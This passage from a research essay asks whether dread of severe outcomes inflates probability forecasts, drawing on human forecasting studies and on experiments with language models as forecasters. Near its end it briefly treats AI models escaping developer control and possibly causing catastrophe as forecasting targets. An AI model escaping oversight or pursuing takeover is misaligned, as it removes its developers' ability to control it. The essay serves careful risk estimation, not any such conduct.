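| Mild | 500 | 70 | 14% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The forecaster is perfectly calibrated overall, so to find the problem the organiser has to sort the events by severity at each level of stated probability. Before anyone knows the outcomes, she should ask people other than the forecasters to rate how bad each event would be. She can then subtract *c* × severity from the recalibration formula. In this example, the correction would divide the odds of severe events by 1.74 and multiply those of mild ones by 1.47.

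Noise alone can produce a table like this one if severe events are less likely than mild ones. Suppose every event has a true probability of either 2% or 20%, and a forecaster who feels no dread mistakes one probability for the other a fifth of the time. Of 1,000 severe events, 100 have a 20% probability. He says 20% for 80 of these and for 180 of the other 900. On average, 19.6 of those 260 events will happen, or 7.5%. If half of the mild events have a 20% probability, the same calculation gives 16.4%. His forecasts look more inflated for severe events, although he makes mistakes at the same rate for severe and mild events.

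Prevention can create the same pattern. If Ben correctly gives ten dams a 15% chance of failing and the owners repair them all, perhaps none will fail. Owners are more likely to repair a dam above a town than one above an empty field, so his forecasts for the severe cases will look worse.

The organiser can reduce the first problem by comparing severe events with mild ones that are about equally rare. A better method is to ask two randomly chosen groups about the same real event and describe its consequences to only one of them. For example, everyone might forecast whether a certain data centre will lose power this month, but only half would read that a hospital depends on it. Any effort to prevent the power loss would affect both groups' question equally, and the outcomes of many such questions would show which group was better calibrated. This works only if the hospital's dependence doesn't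 bear on the likelihood of a power loss, and a reader might reasonably guess that a data centre serving a hospital has better backup power.

### Judging causes of death

Psychologists were comparing people's estimates of harm with known answers long before forecasting tournaments. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked 74 people to estimate how many Americans die each year from each of 40 causes. As a starting point, they told one group that car accidents kill 50,000 and the other that electrocution kills 1,000. The table shows some of the average estimates, calculated as geometric means to limit the influence of extreme answers.

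| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Estimate by group told about car accidents | Estimate by group told about electrocution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 3,280 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

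People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, but severity isn't needed to explain this. Noise at the ends of a scale is known to produce the same pattern, and anchoring probably contributed, since the group that started from the larger number gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes listed.

But people also made errors about particular causes. Tornadoes killed slightly fewer people than lightning, yet both groups' estimates for tornadoes were more than five times their estimates for lightning. Severity may be a reason, because although every question was about deaths, and so about much the same harm, a tornado can kill several people at once.

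To look for the source of these errors, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked other people to rate the causes in various ways, and counted the deaths reported in a local newspaper on 184 days. The newspaper reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicides were more common. How often a cause appeared in the news predicted the errors better than any other single measure. The number of people killed in a typical fatal episode also helped to predict them, but the likelihood that a condition would kill someone who had it did not.

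Memory therefore explains these errors better than severity does. The closest measure of severity is the number killed per episode, but over half of the causes had a rating of exactly 1, so the result depends on a few disasters, which also make the news. The newspaper reported 36 tornado deaths and one lightning death, and readers could have overestimated tornado deaths just by remembering the coverage. Someone who learns about AI mainly from reports of its failures could make the same mistake without feeling any dread.

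Telling people about the problem didn't help. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned 30 students that publicity and vivid memories could distort their answers, and these students did no better than 22 who received no warning. In a second attempt, people saw earlier participants' answers and tried to improve them. Those who had read about the likely causes of error got closer to the truth 53.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for those who hadn't.

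Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that a statistical correction might work better for the general tendency to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. The correction would not remove errors specific to individual causes. In the group told about car accidents, the curve linking estimates to actual deaths showed the two were equal at about 800, so a correction based on that curve would hardly change an estimate near 800. The group's estimates for floods and asthma were both near 800, but floods killed 205 people and asthma killed 1,886.

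### Tournament records

Forecasters can be very well calibrated on important questions. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts about world events, made by 2,860 people over three years. On average, forecasters were about three percentage points more confident than their accuracy justified. Training combined with teamwork reduced this gap to one point. The training took about an hour and included advice to consider how often similar events had happened.

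However, a measure of overconfidence can miss inflated forecasts of disaster. Someone who puts the chance of a war at 10% when it is really 5% is 90% confident that there will be peace. Over many such questions, they will be right 95% of the time, so their fear makes them look *under*confident. If they are overconfident about elections, the two errors may cancel in the average.

Newer data cover far more questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes a 2026 analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Severity might have contributed to that bias, but domains such as war and public health differ from sport in many other ways, including how rare their events are and how much people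 know about them.

No published tournament analysis, including work from 2025 and 2026, appears to have compared harmful and neutral events at the same stated probability while accounting for how rare they were. To make this comparison, a researcher with an existing archive would mainly need to have people rate the severity of its questions.

### Counting rare events

Most forecasts of catastrophe are low probabilities, which take a huge number of questions to check. Suppose an organiser asks 100 questions, forecasters give each event a 1% chance, and that probability is exactly right. The chance that none of the events happens is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. The chance of exactly one is 37.0% and of exactly two is 18.5%, which leaves about 8% for three or more. So even if three events happen, three times the expected number, the forecasts may be correct.

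Telling a true rate of 3% from one of 1% takes about 300 questions. The organiser might call the forecasts too low if seven or more events happen. At a true rate of 1%, the expected number of events is three, and there is only about a 3% chance of seven or more. That chance rises to about 80% if the true rate is 3%, where the expected number is nine.

The severity effect causes the opposite error, which is harder to detect. Suppose the forecasts are still 1% but the true rate is a third of that. With 300 questions, the expected number of events is now one instead of three. If the forecasts were accurate, the organiser would still see no events about 5% of the time, so she can reasonably call them inflated only if she sees none. When they are three times too high, she sees none only 37% of the time. She needs about 900 questions to raise her chance of detecting the error to 80%.

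Comparing severe and mild events takes even more questions. Suppose events forecast at 1% happen 1% of the time when mild and 0.5% of the time when severe. An 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 4,700 questions of each kind. If the forecasts are 10%, and mild events happen 10% of the time and severe events 5%, about 430 of each kind are enough.

More forecasters can't make up for a shortage of questions. Moore and colleagues analysed half a million forecasts, but these covered only 344 questions. These calculations also assume that the events are independent, but a single flaw in a popular AI model could settle twenty questions about AI incidents at once.

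The outcome of one question gives almost no evidence about which forecast was right. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. Suppose an official thinks that 0.3% and 3% are equally likely to be the right forecast. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, she should raise her confidence in the lower number from 50% to 50.7%.

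### What AI forecasters got wrong

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy had no clear relation to how worried they were about extinction. That finding is based on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that the Forecasting Research Institute could score by the time of its follow-up. The record so far gives little reason to trust the more worried forecasters over the less worried ones, or the reverse.

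It is also a weak test of forecasts about disasters. Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Anyone who gave those events a very low probability would have scored well, but the scores can't show whether 1% or 0.01% was the better answer.

On the AI questions alone, experts did better than superforecasters. Across four benchmarks, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI achieved, and superforecasters 9.7%. In July 2025, AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

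The AI experts' more accurate forecasts of AI progress may not be a reason to trust their higher probabilities of extinction. In both AI and climate technology, experts expected faster technical progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50.

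Later scores show a similar pattern for AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with earlier forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem like those on the Millennium Prize list until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to a problem on that list, about the equations of fluid flow. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that even that summer, top forecasters had given AI only a 5% chance of solving one within the year.

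There are exceptions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that most median forecasts for that year's benchmarks were fairly close. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result 40.7%. The worst miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 20 points too low. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found the opposite error in their own scenario of a rapid rise to superintelligence. Measured progress ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

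None of this shows whether people overestimate the chance of catastrophe. Suppose Gita puts the chance that companies build a dangerously capable AI by 2035 at 20%, and the chance that it then causes a catastrophe at 10%. Her overall forecast is 2%. If the evidence supports 60% and 2%, the overall forecast should be 1.2%, so Gita has overestimated the risk despite badly underestimating AI's progress. If she had given 3% for the second step, her overall forecast would have been 0.6%, which is too low, even though she would still have overestimated the danger of the AI once built.

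The causes of the errors may differ too. Todd attributes making some low forecasts to two mistakes that have nothing to do with how frightening AI is. One was doubting that a recent acceleration would last. The other was misjudging how benchmark scores grow, since a jump from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

Capability questions could still be useful for comparison with questions about severe outcomes. If forecasters gave harmless AI milestones half the probability they should have, but were right about equally rare AI accidents, dread might have raised their accident forecasts enough to offset a general tendency to underestimate. An organiser who checked only the accident forecasts would see no bias.

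### From an AI incident to an AI catastrophe

To correct forecasts of extinction, an organiser would have to learn the correction from more frequent events. The Forecasting Research Institute publishes forecasts of harm from AI-related incidents at several levels of severity, each defined by a number of deaths or an equivalent amount of illness or economic damage, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion. Language models make these forecasts, but an organiser could ask people similar questions and score their answers about the smaller incidents. It might be better to ask about deaths and money separately, since people probably dread $220 billion of damage less than 100,000 deaths.

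A correction based on questions that resolve carries over to extinction forecasts only if the same error affects both. Suppose events that forecasters give a 10% chance happen 15% of the time, because AI is advancing faster than they expect. Recalibration multiplies their odds by 1.59, which would turn a 5% forecast of extinction into 7.7%. If dread had already raised that forecast from 2% to 5%, the correction would increase the error.

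Even if dread causes both errors, the organiser has to know how they grow with severity. Suppose she finds that each tenfold increase in deaths adds 0.1 to forecasters' log odds. Human extinction would kill about eight billion people, which is nearly nine tenfold increases from an accident that kills ten. If the pattern continues up to extinction, she should reduce a forecast of 5% to 2.1%. If dread stops growing at 1,000 deaths, she should reduce it only to 4.1%. She can't determine which correction is right from questions about small accidents.

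The two forecasts also need to be similarly uncertain. According to the caution account, people adjust their answers more when they are less sure, so severity might have almost no effect on forecasts of incidents with a long record but a large effect on forecasts of extinction.

Their reasons for answering must also be similar. Anna might forecast honestly on small questions, because they affect her score and hardly anyone reads them, but exaggerate the chance of extinction to persuade a government. Her excellent record would make the exaggeration more convincing.

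There is little evidence on whether forecasting skill transfers. Moore and colleagues note that earlier calibration training had limited benefits outside the setting where people learned it. Open Philanthropy points out that its long-range forecasts may not be comparable to past forecasting exercises, because the questions, training and methods differ. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found too many confounding factors to draw confident conclusions, and offers no formula for correcting long-term forecasts. It seems especially unwise to assume that skill transfers to forecasting AI. Alexander calls AI an anomaly because methods that work well in other fields have repeatedly underestimated its progress, although some experts dispute that there is a special problem.

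Morris reports that experts and superforecasters in the tournament often agreed about the near future but disagreed strongly about extinction. When both groups expect the same result in 2030, that result can't show which group is right about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore wants to reward people for finding short-run questions on which the two groups disagree.

An organiser could also test the transfer assumption on a smaller scale. She would learn a correction from forecasts of AI incidents that kill fewer than ten people, apply it unchanged to forecasts of incidents that kill between ten and 1,000, and check whether it improves them. If it didn't, she would have no good reason to use it for extinction. Even if it did, using it for extinction would mean extrapolating from 1,000 deaths to eight billion. Collecting enough incidents for even this smaller test could take decades.

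Calibrating on resolved questions is safest for steps that an incident and a catastrophe have in common. A model has to get out of its developer's control before it can do either mild or terrible harm outside, so past escapes could help correct the estimated probability of the next one. They would be much less useful for predicting what an escaped model might do if it were capable of killing everybody.

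## Tests on language models used as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute already uses language models to forecast harm from AI incidents, and other researchers use them in place of expert panels. These models have no family or property at risk, but their forecasts could contain the same severity effect as people's because they learn from text that people wrote.

### Asking one forecaster both versions

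A model answers from its *context*, the text it receives before it replies. A fresh context contains no record of earlier questions unless someone supplies one, so a researcher can show the same model the sour orchard in one context and the poisonous orchard in another. The researcher can then measure a severity gap for a single forecaster. This is hard to do with a person, who may remember the first answer and repeat it, as Clara did with her 12%.

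Yamin, Tang and colleagues use separate contexts for a similar reason in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). Asking people what they believe can change what they do next, and separate contexts avoid this effect in models. The researchers also note that it is hard to make a payment credible to a model, so paying for accuracy is of little use here.

A researcher can easily ask a model the same question a thousand times, but the answers would cover only one story, so the test needs many different stories. If the gap varies between stories with a standard deviation of ten points, about 90 matched pairs give an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of three points. The stories should also be new, because the published experiments may be in the model's training data.

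A model may state a probability without having a judged probability behind it. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single hidden number could explain a model's answers. They asked models 16 different questions about each case, some requesting a probability and others a decision. The cases came from kidney screening, a game of hidden roles and social science experiments. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the answers about a case predicted the rest well. Stated probabilities were fairly good measures of that number.

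Yamin and colleagues tested whether a model's stated probability contains all the model's information about a patient. If it does, then also knowing the model's decision shouldn't improve predictions of the diagnosis. In their medical tasks the decisions did improve predictions, though only slightly for the strongest models. A capable model's stated probability is therefore worth studying, but it may omit some of that information.

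### Complementary pairs

A *complementary pair* is two questions asked separately, one about the probability that an event happens and the other about the probability that it doesn't. The answers should add up to 100%. If a forecaster gives 60% both to a dam failing and to it holding, a trader can sell the forecaster two tickets at 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the dam fails and the other paying $1 if it holds. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out $1 in either case.

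Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used this check and nine others on earlier models. Its attraction is that nobody has to wait for the outcome, so they could include questions that resolve in 2028. With *p* and *q* as the two answers, their measure of inconsistency is

−2 ln[√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)]

Answers of 50% and 60% miss the correct total by ten points, as do answers of 89% and 1%. The measure is about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second, because ten points matter more near the ends of the scale.

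More consistent models tended to forecast more accurately. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, accuracy didn't improve. Forecasts can be consistent but inaccurate, as when a forecaster gives 10% and 90% to a pair of outcomes whose real chances are 1% and 99%.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, turned complementary pairs into a test for optimism. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, of failure. Each model answered every question five to ten times. The score for each scenario is

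P(success) − [100 − P(failure)]

A positive score counts as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. Average scores ranged from +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash to −7.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fourteen models had positive scores, and only Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 had negative ones.

When a scenario stated the probability, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, every model reported it correctly and the bias disappeared. The caution account also predicts no shift when the probability is known. But this control mostly shows that models can copy a number or calculate the odds of a die roll.

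### What the OptimismBench score measures

Without the brackets, the score is P(success) + P(failure) − 100. It does not show which answer is too high. A model scores +10 whether it gives 60% to success and 50% to failure or 50% to success and 60% to failure. A model that answers 80% and 20% where the evidence supports 50% and 50% scores zero, although it is too optimistic by 30 percentage points.

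Cho and Koshiyama open with the example of a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. The model's score would be −15, which counts as pessimism.

A little algebra shows what has gone wrong. Let *p* be the chance of success that the evidence supports, in percentage points. Suppose a model adds *a* points to whichever event the question mentions. It also adds *v* points to good outcomes and takes *v* from bad ones, which is what optimism normally means. Its two answers are then:

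- success: *p* + *a* + *v*
- failure: 100 − *p* + *a* − *v*

The two answers add up to 100 + 2*a*, so the score is 2*a* and the optimism, *v*, cancels out. The difference between the answers contains *v*, but it also contains *p*, which nobody knows.

A severity effect can even look like optimism in the score, or not appear there at all. If a frightening failure raises the failure answer by five points and leaves the success answer unchanged, the score rises by five points. If it also lowers the success answer by five points, the score doesn't change.

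The appendix partly addresses this by reporting how far each model's average answers were from 50. The table converts those distances back into average answers.

| Model | Success | Failure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 |
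| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 |

GPT-5.4, Haiku 4.5 and Pro 3.1 count as optimistic, yet they gave failure a higher average probability than success. Cho and Koshiyama accept that GPT-5.4-mini's score comes from inflating the probabilities of both success and failure, which they call "compound overclaim", rather than from optimism. They also conclude that Sonnet 4.6 underestimates opportunities but is nearly accurate about risks. That conclusion assumes that the right average answer is 50%, which nothing about the scenarios guarantees. If the true averages were 45% for success and 55% for failure, Sonnet was nearly right about success and about six points too low on failure.

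A simpler reading is that most of these models overestimate the probability of whatever event the question mentions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar bias in three models, which overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 points on resolved questions. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no".

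*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) describes another possible cause, which Zhu and Griffiths proposed. A model may mix the same starting guess into every probability judgment. If that guess is 60% and the model moves each answer a quarter of the way towards it, two answers that should each be 50% become 52.5% and add up to 105%. Neither a lean towards "yes" nor a fixed starting guess depends on whether an outcome is good or bad.

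Cho and Koshiyama also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones. Its average answer then fell by 3.6 points. The score adds two answers together, so if both fell by 3.6 points, the model's +10.0 score would fall by 7.2, or nearly three quarters, rather than the third or so that Cho and Koshiyama describe. A model that followed the warning exactly would lower its success answers and raise its failure answers, so its score might not change.

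### Combining the two kinds of pair

Before anyone knows the outcome, complementary pairs can show that at least one of two answers is wrong. They also work for extinction, which has an opposite (humanity survives) but no milder event to match it with. But a researcher needs a matched pair to show that dread caused the error.

Using both kinds of pair together can show more than either one alone. In the bridge cable story, a model would estimate the chance that the cable snaps and the chance that it holds, each with a mild and a severe consequence, answering each of the four questions in a separate context. The table shows two ways severity could add three points to the chance of snapping.

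| Version | Snaps | Holds |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 12% | 88% |
| Severe, both answers move | 15% | 85% |
| Severe, only one answer moves | 15% | 88% |

If both answers move, severity seems to have changed the model's overall estimate, and OptimismBench's score would be zero. If only one moves, severity has changed how the model responds to a question about something alarming. The score would then be +3, and asking about the safe outcome would avoid the problem.

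### Adding costs to the question

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a matched-pair experiment on models. The experiment varies how bad a mistake would be and keeps the evidence the same. The researchers turned records from 20 public datasets into 200 short cases, including one about a student who has passed none of nine courses and may drop out.

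Six small models each estimated the probability of the event five times, without any mention of an action or payoff, and the answers were averaged. Then, in a fresh context, each model was given a decision to make, and it gave a new probability and chose an action. For example, unnecessary academic support might cost 100 and failing to support a student who drops out 1,000, so support is worthwhile above a probability of 100/(100 + 1,000), or 9.1%. With five pairs of costs, eight ways of describing the decision and two repetitions, each way of prompting a model required 16,000 prompts.

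The costs changed the models' probabilities, though they shouldn't have. Yamin and colleagues measured the slight variation in a model's answers to the same question and removed it. The remaining shift was 10 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt style. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions also contradicted the probability they had just given.

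Training the models to keep their original probability reduced the shift to between 2 and 12 points when they gave short, direct answers. After this training, the shift was two to three times as large on unfamiliar subjects as on familiar ones. An AI catastrophe would be an unfamiliar subject for a model trained this way on student records.

These shifts are large, but they aren't necessarily a severity effect, because the measure ignores direction. If costs raise half of a model's answers by 20 points and lower the other half by 20, the average shift is 20 points and the average severity effect is zero. The experiment could still be used to test for a severity effect, because a missed event cost ten times as much as a false alarm in some prompts, and the reverse was true in others. If caution works in models as it seems to in people, the probabilities should be higher when a missed event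 costs more.

Severity might still affect the trained models' probabilities. They were trained to match their own earlier answers, and a question about a terrible event may have inflated those answers before anyone mentioned costs.

A decision should take into account how bad each possible error would be. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. Comparing the two answers shows how heavily a model weighs a missed emergency. For example, a model that refers patients whenever it puts the probability above 10% behaves as if missing an emergency were nine times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

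With no instructions, this ratio varied a lot between models. When the researchers specified a ratio, capable models generally moved their recommendations in the right direction, although the Claude models moved less than they should have. So if an AI company asks a model whether to delay a release, the answer depends on a weighting the company didn't choose. The company would do better to ask the model for the probability and apply its own threshold.

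### Putting probabilities in a standard form

A model's advice can also change when only the wording of a probability changes. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in health, finance, careers and law. In each, the chance of a good outcome was 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. A gain version might give a 60% chance of success, and the matching loss version a 40% chance of not succeeding. Seven models then advised for or against the action, or answered that they were uncertain.

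The advice differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of cases. It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6%. The most common change was from "uncertain" in the gain version to "no" in the loss version.

Zhang and colleagues then tried two remedies on three of the models, using 32 scenarios in a more conversational style. Stating both probabilities in every prompt, such as a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure, cut the changes from 34.2% of cases to 6.7%, about the same rate as when the models answered an identical prompt again. Telling the models to work out both probabilities and rely on them was less effective, leaving changes in 22.8% of cases.

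This experiment was about advice. The prompts supplied the probabilities, and the consequences were equally bad in both versions, so the experiment doesn't show that a standard form reduces the severity effect. Also, no bad outcome had a probability below 20%.

An organiser could borrow the idea by asking a model for the chance of a catastrophe and the chance of no catastrophe in the same answer. The two numbers would almost certainly add up to 100%, which would remove the inconsistency OptimismBench detects. This would not correct an inflated estimate, because a model that gave too high a chance of catastrophe, such as 10%, would then give 90% for no catastrophe.

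### Fear inside a model

No published study, including work from 2026, appears to have compared the probabilities language models give for matched pairs of outcomes that differ only in severity, whether about AI or anything else. One experiment, however, shows that something like fear can change a model's judgment of danger.

Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, studied a model that inspects photographs of buildings taken after earthquakes. Zhou used emotional pictures that showed no damaged buildings to find a pattern of internal activity linked to fear. Adding that pattern while the model judged buildings raised the number of unsafe buildings it flagged from 10 to 28 out of 37 (27.0% to 75.7%). Adding a pattern linked to happiness, or a random one of the same strength, had no significant effect.

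Zhou's statistics imply that the model also wrongly flagged 10 of the 28 other buildings as unsafe, where before it had flagged none. It needed less evidence to call a building unsafe, but hadn't become better at recognising damage. However, the model gave verdicts rather than probabilities, and Zhou added the fear artificially, so it is still unknown whether a description of mass death would have a similar effect on a forecast.

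### Model forecasts of AI catastrophe

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the general question from AI Impacts' 2023 survey about extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers in the survey gave a median of 5%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 0% and 70%.

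The 241 models' estimates differ far less than the researchers' do, but they aren't independent. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks they probably repeat what people have written. If dread inflated the published estimates, the models may be repeating the inflated numbers.

More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. This could reflect a better understanding of the danger or closer familiarity with alarming arguments, and one question about one severe outcome isn't enough to tell which.

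The survey's respondents gave a higher median answer when the question named a failure to control AI as the cause. A researcher could easily test models for the same effect by giving each one both that version and the general one in fresh contexts, then counting how many assign the narrower version a higher probability. This would show whether naming a frightening cause raises a model's answer, but it still wouldn't isolate the effect of severity.

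### Checking human forecasts against models

Agreement between people and models is weak evidence that either is right. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that simulated experts stayed within 6% of human experts' probabilities on average. This is useful for anyone who wants a cheap substitute for a panel, but if the panel overestimated a frightening risk, the model may have reproduced the error.

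Adding more models doesn't solve this if they err in the same direction. The averaged forecasts of the three models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* would still be 11 points too high.

Models may be more useful for ranking risks than for estimating their probabilities. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) asked models how likely an attacker with AI help would be to develop working malware. One model gave consistently higher probabilities than the human experts but ranked the tasks in the same order. An official could use such a model to check which steps towards a catastrophe the human panel considers most likely, without relying on the model's exact probabilities.

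Before using a model as a check on dread, an organiser should test it with matched pairs about AI, such as the escaped copy and the power stations. Each version needs its own context, and the cases should differ clearly in likelihood, as they should when people answer. A model that shows no severity gap on those questions would be a reasonable check on a human panel's estimate of the probability that an AI model escapes. If the panel's estimate is 15% and the model's is 12%, the organiser has a reason to review the evidence, though dread is only one possible explanation for the difference. The organiser has no matched pair, for either the panel or the model, on whether an escaped model would kill everyone.
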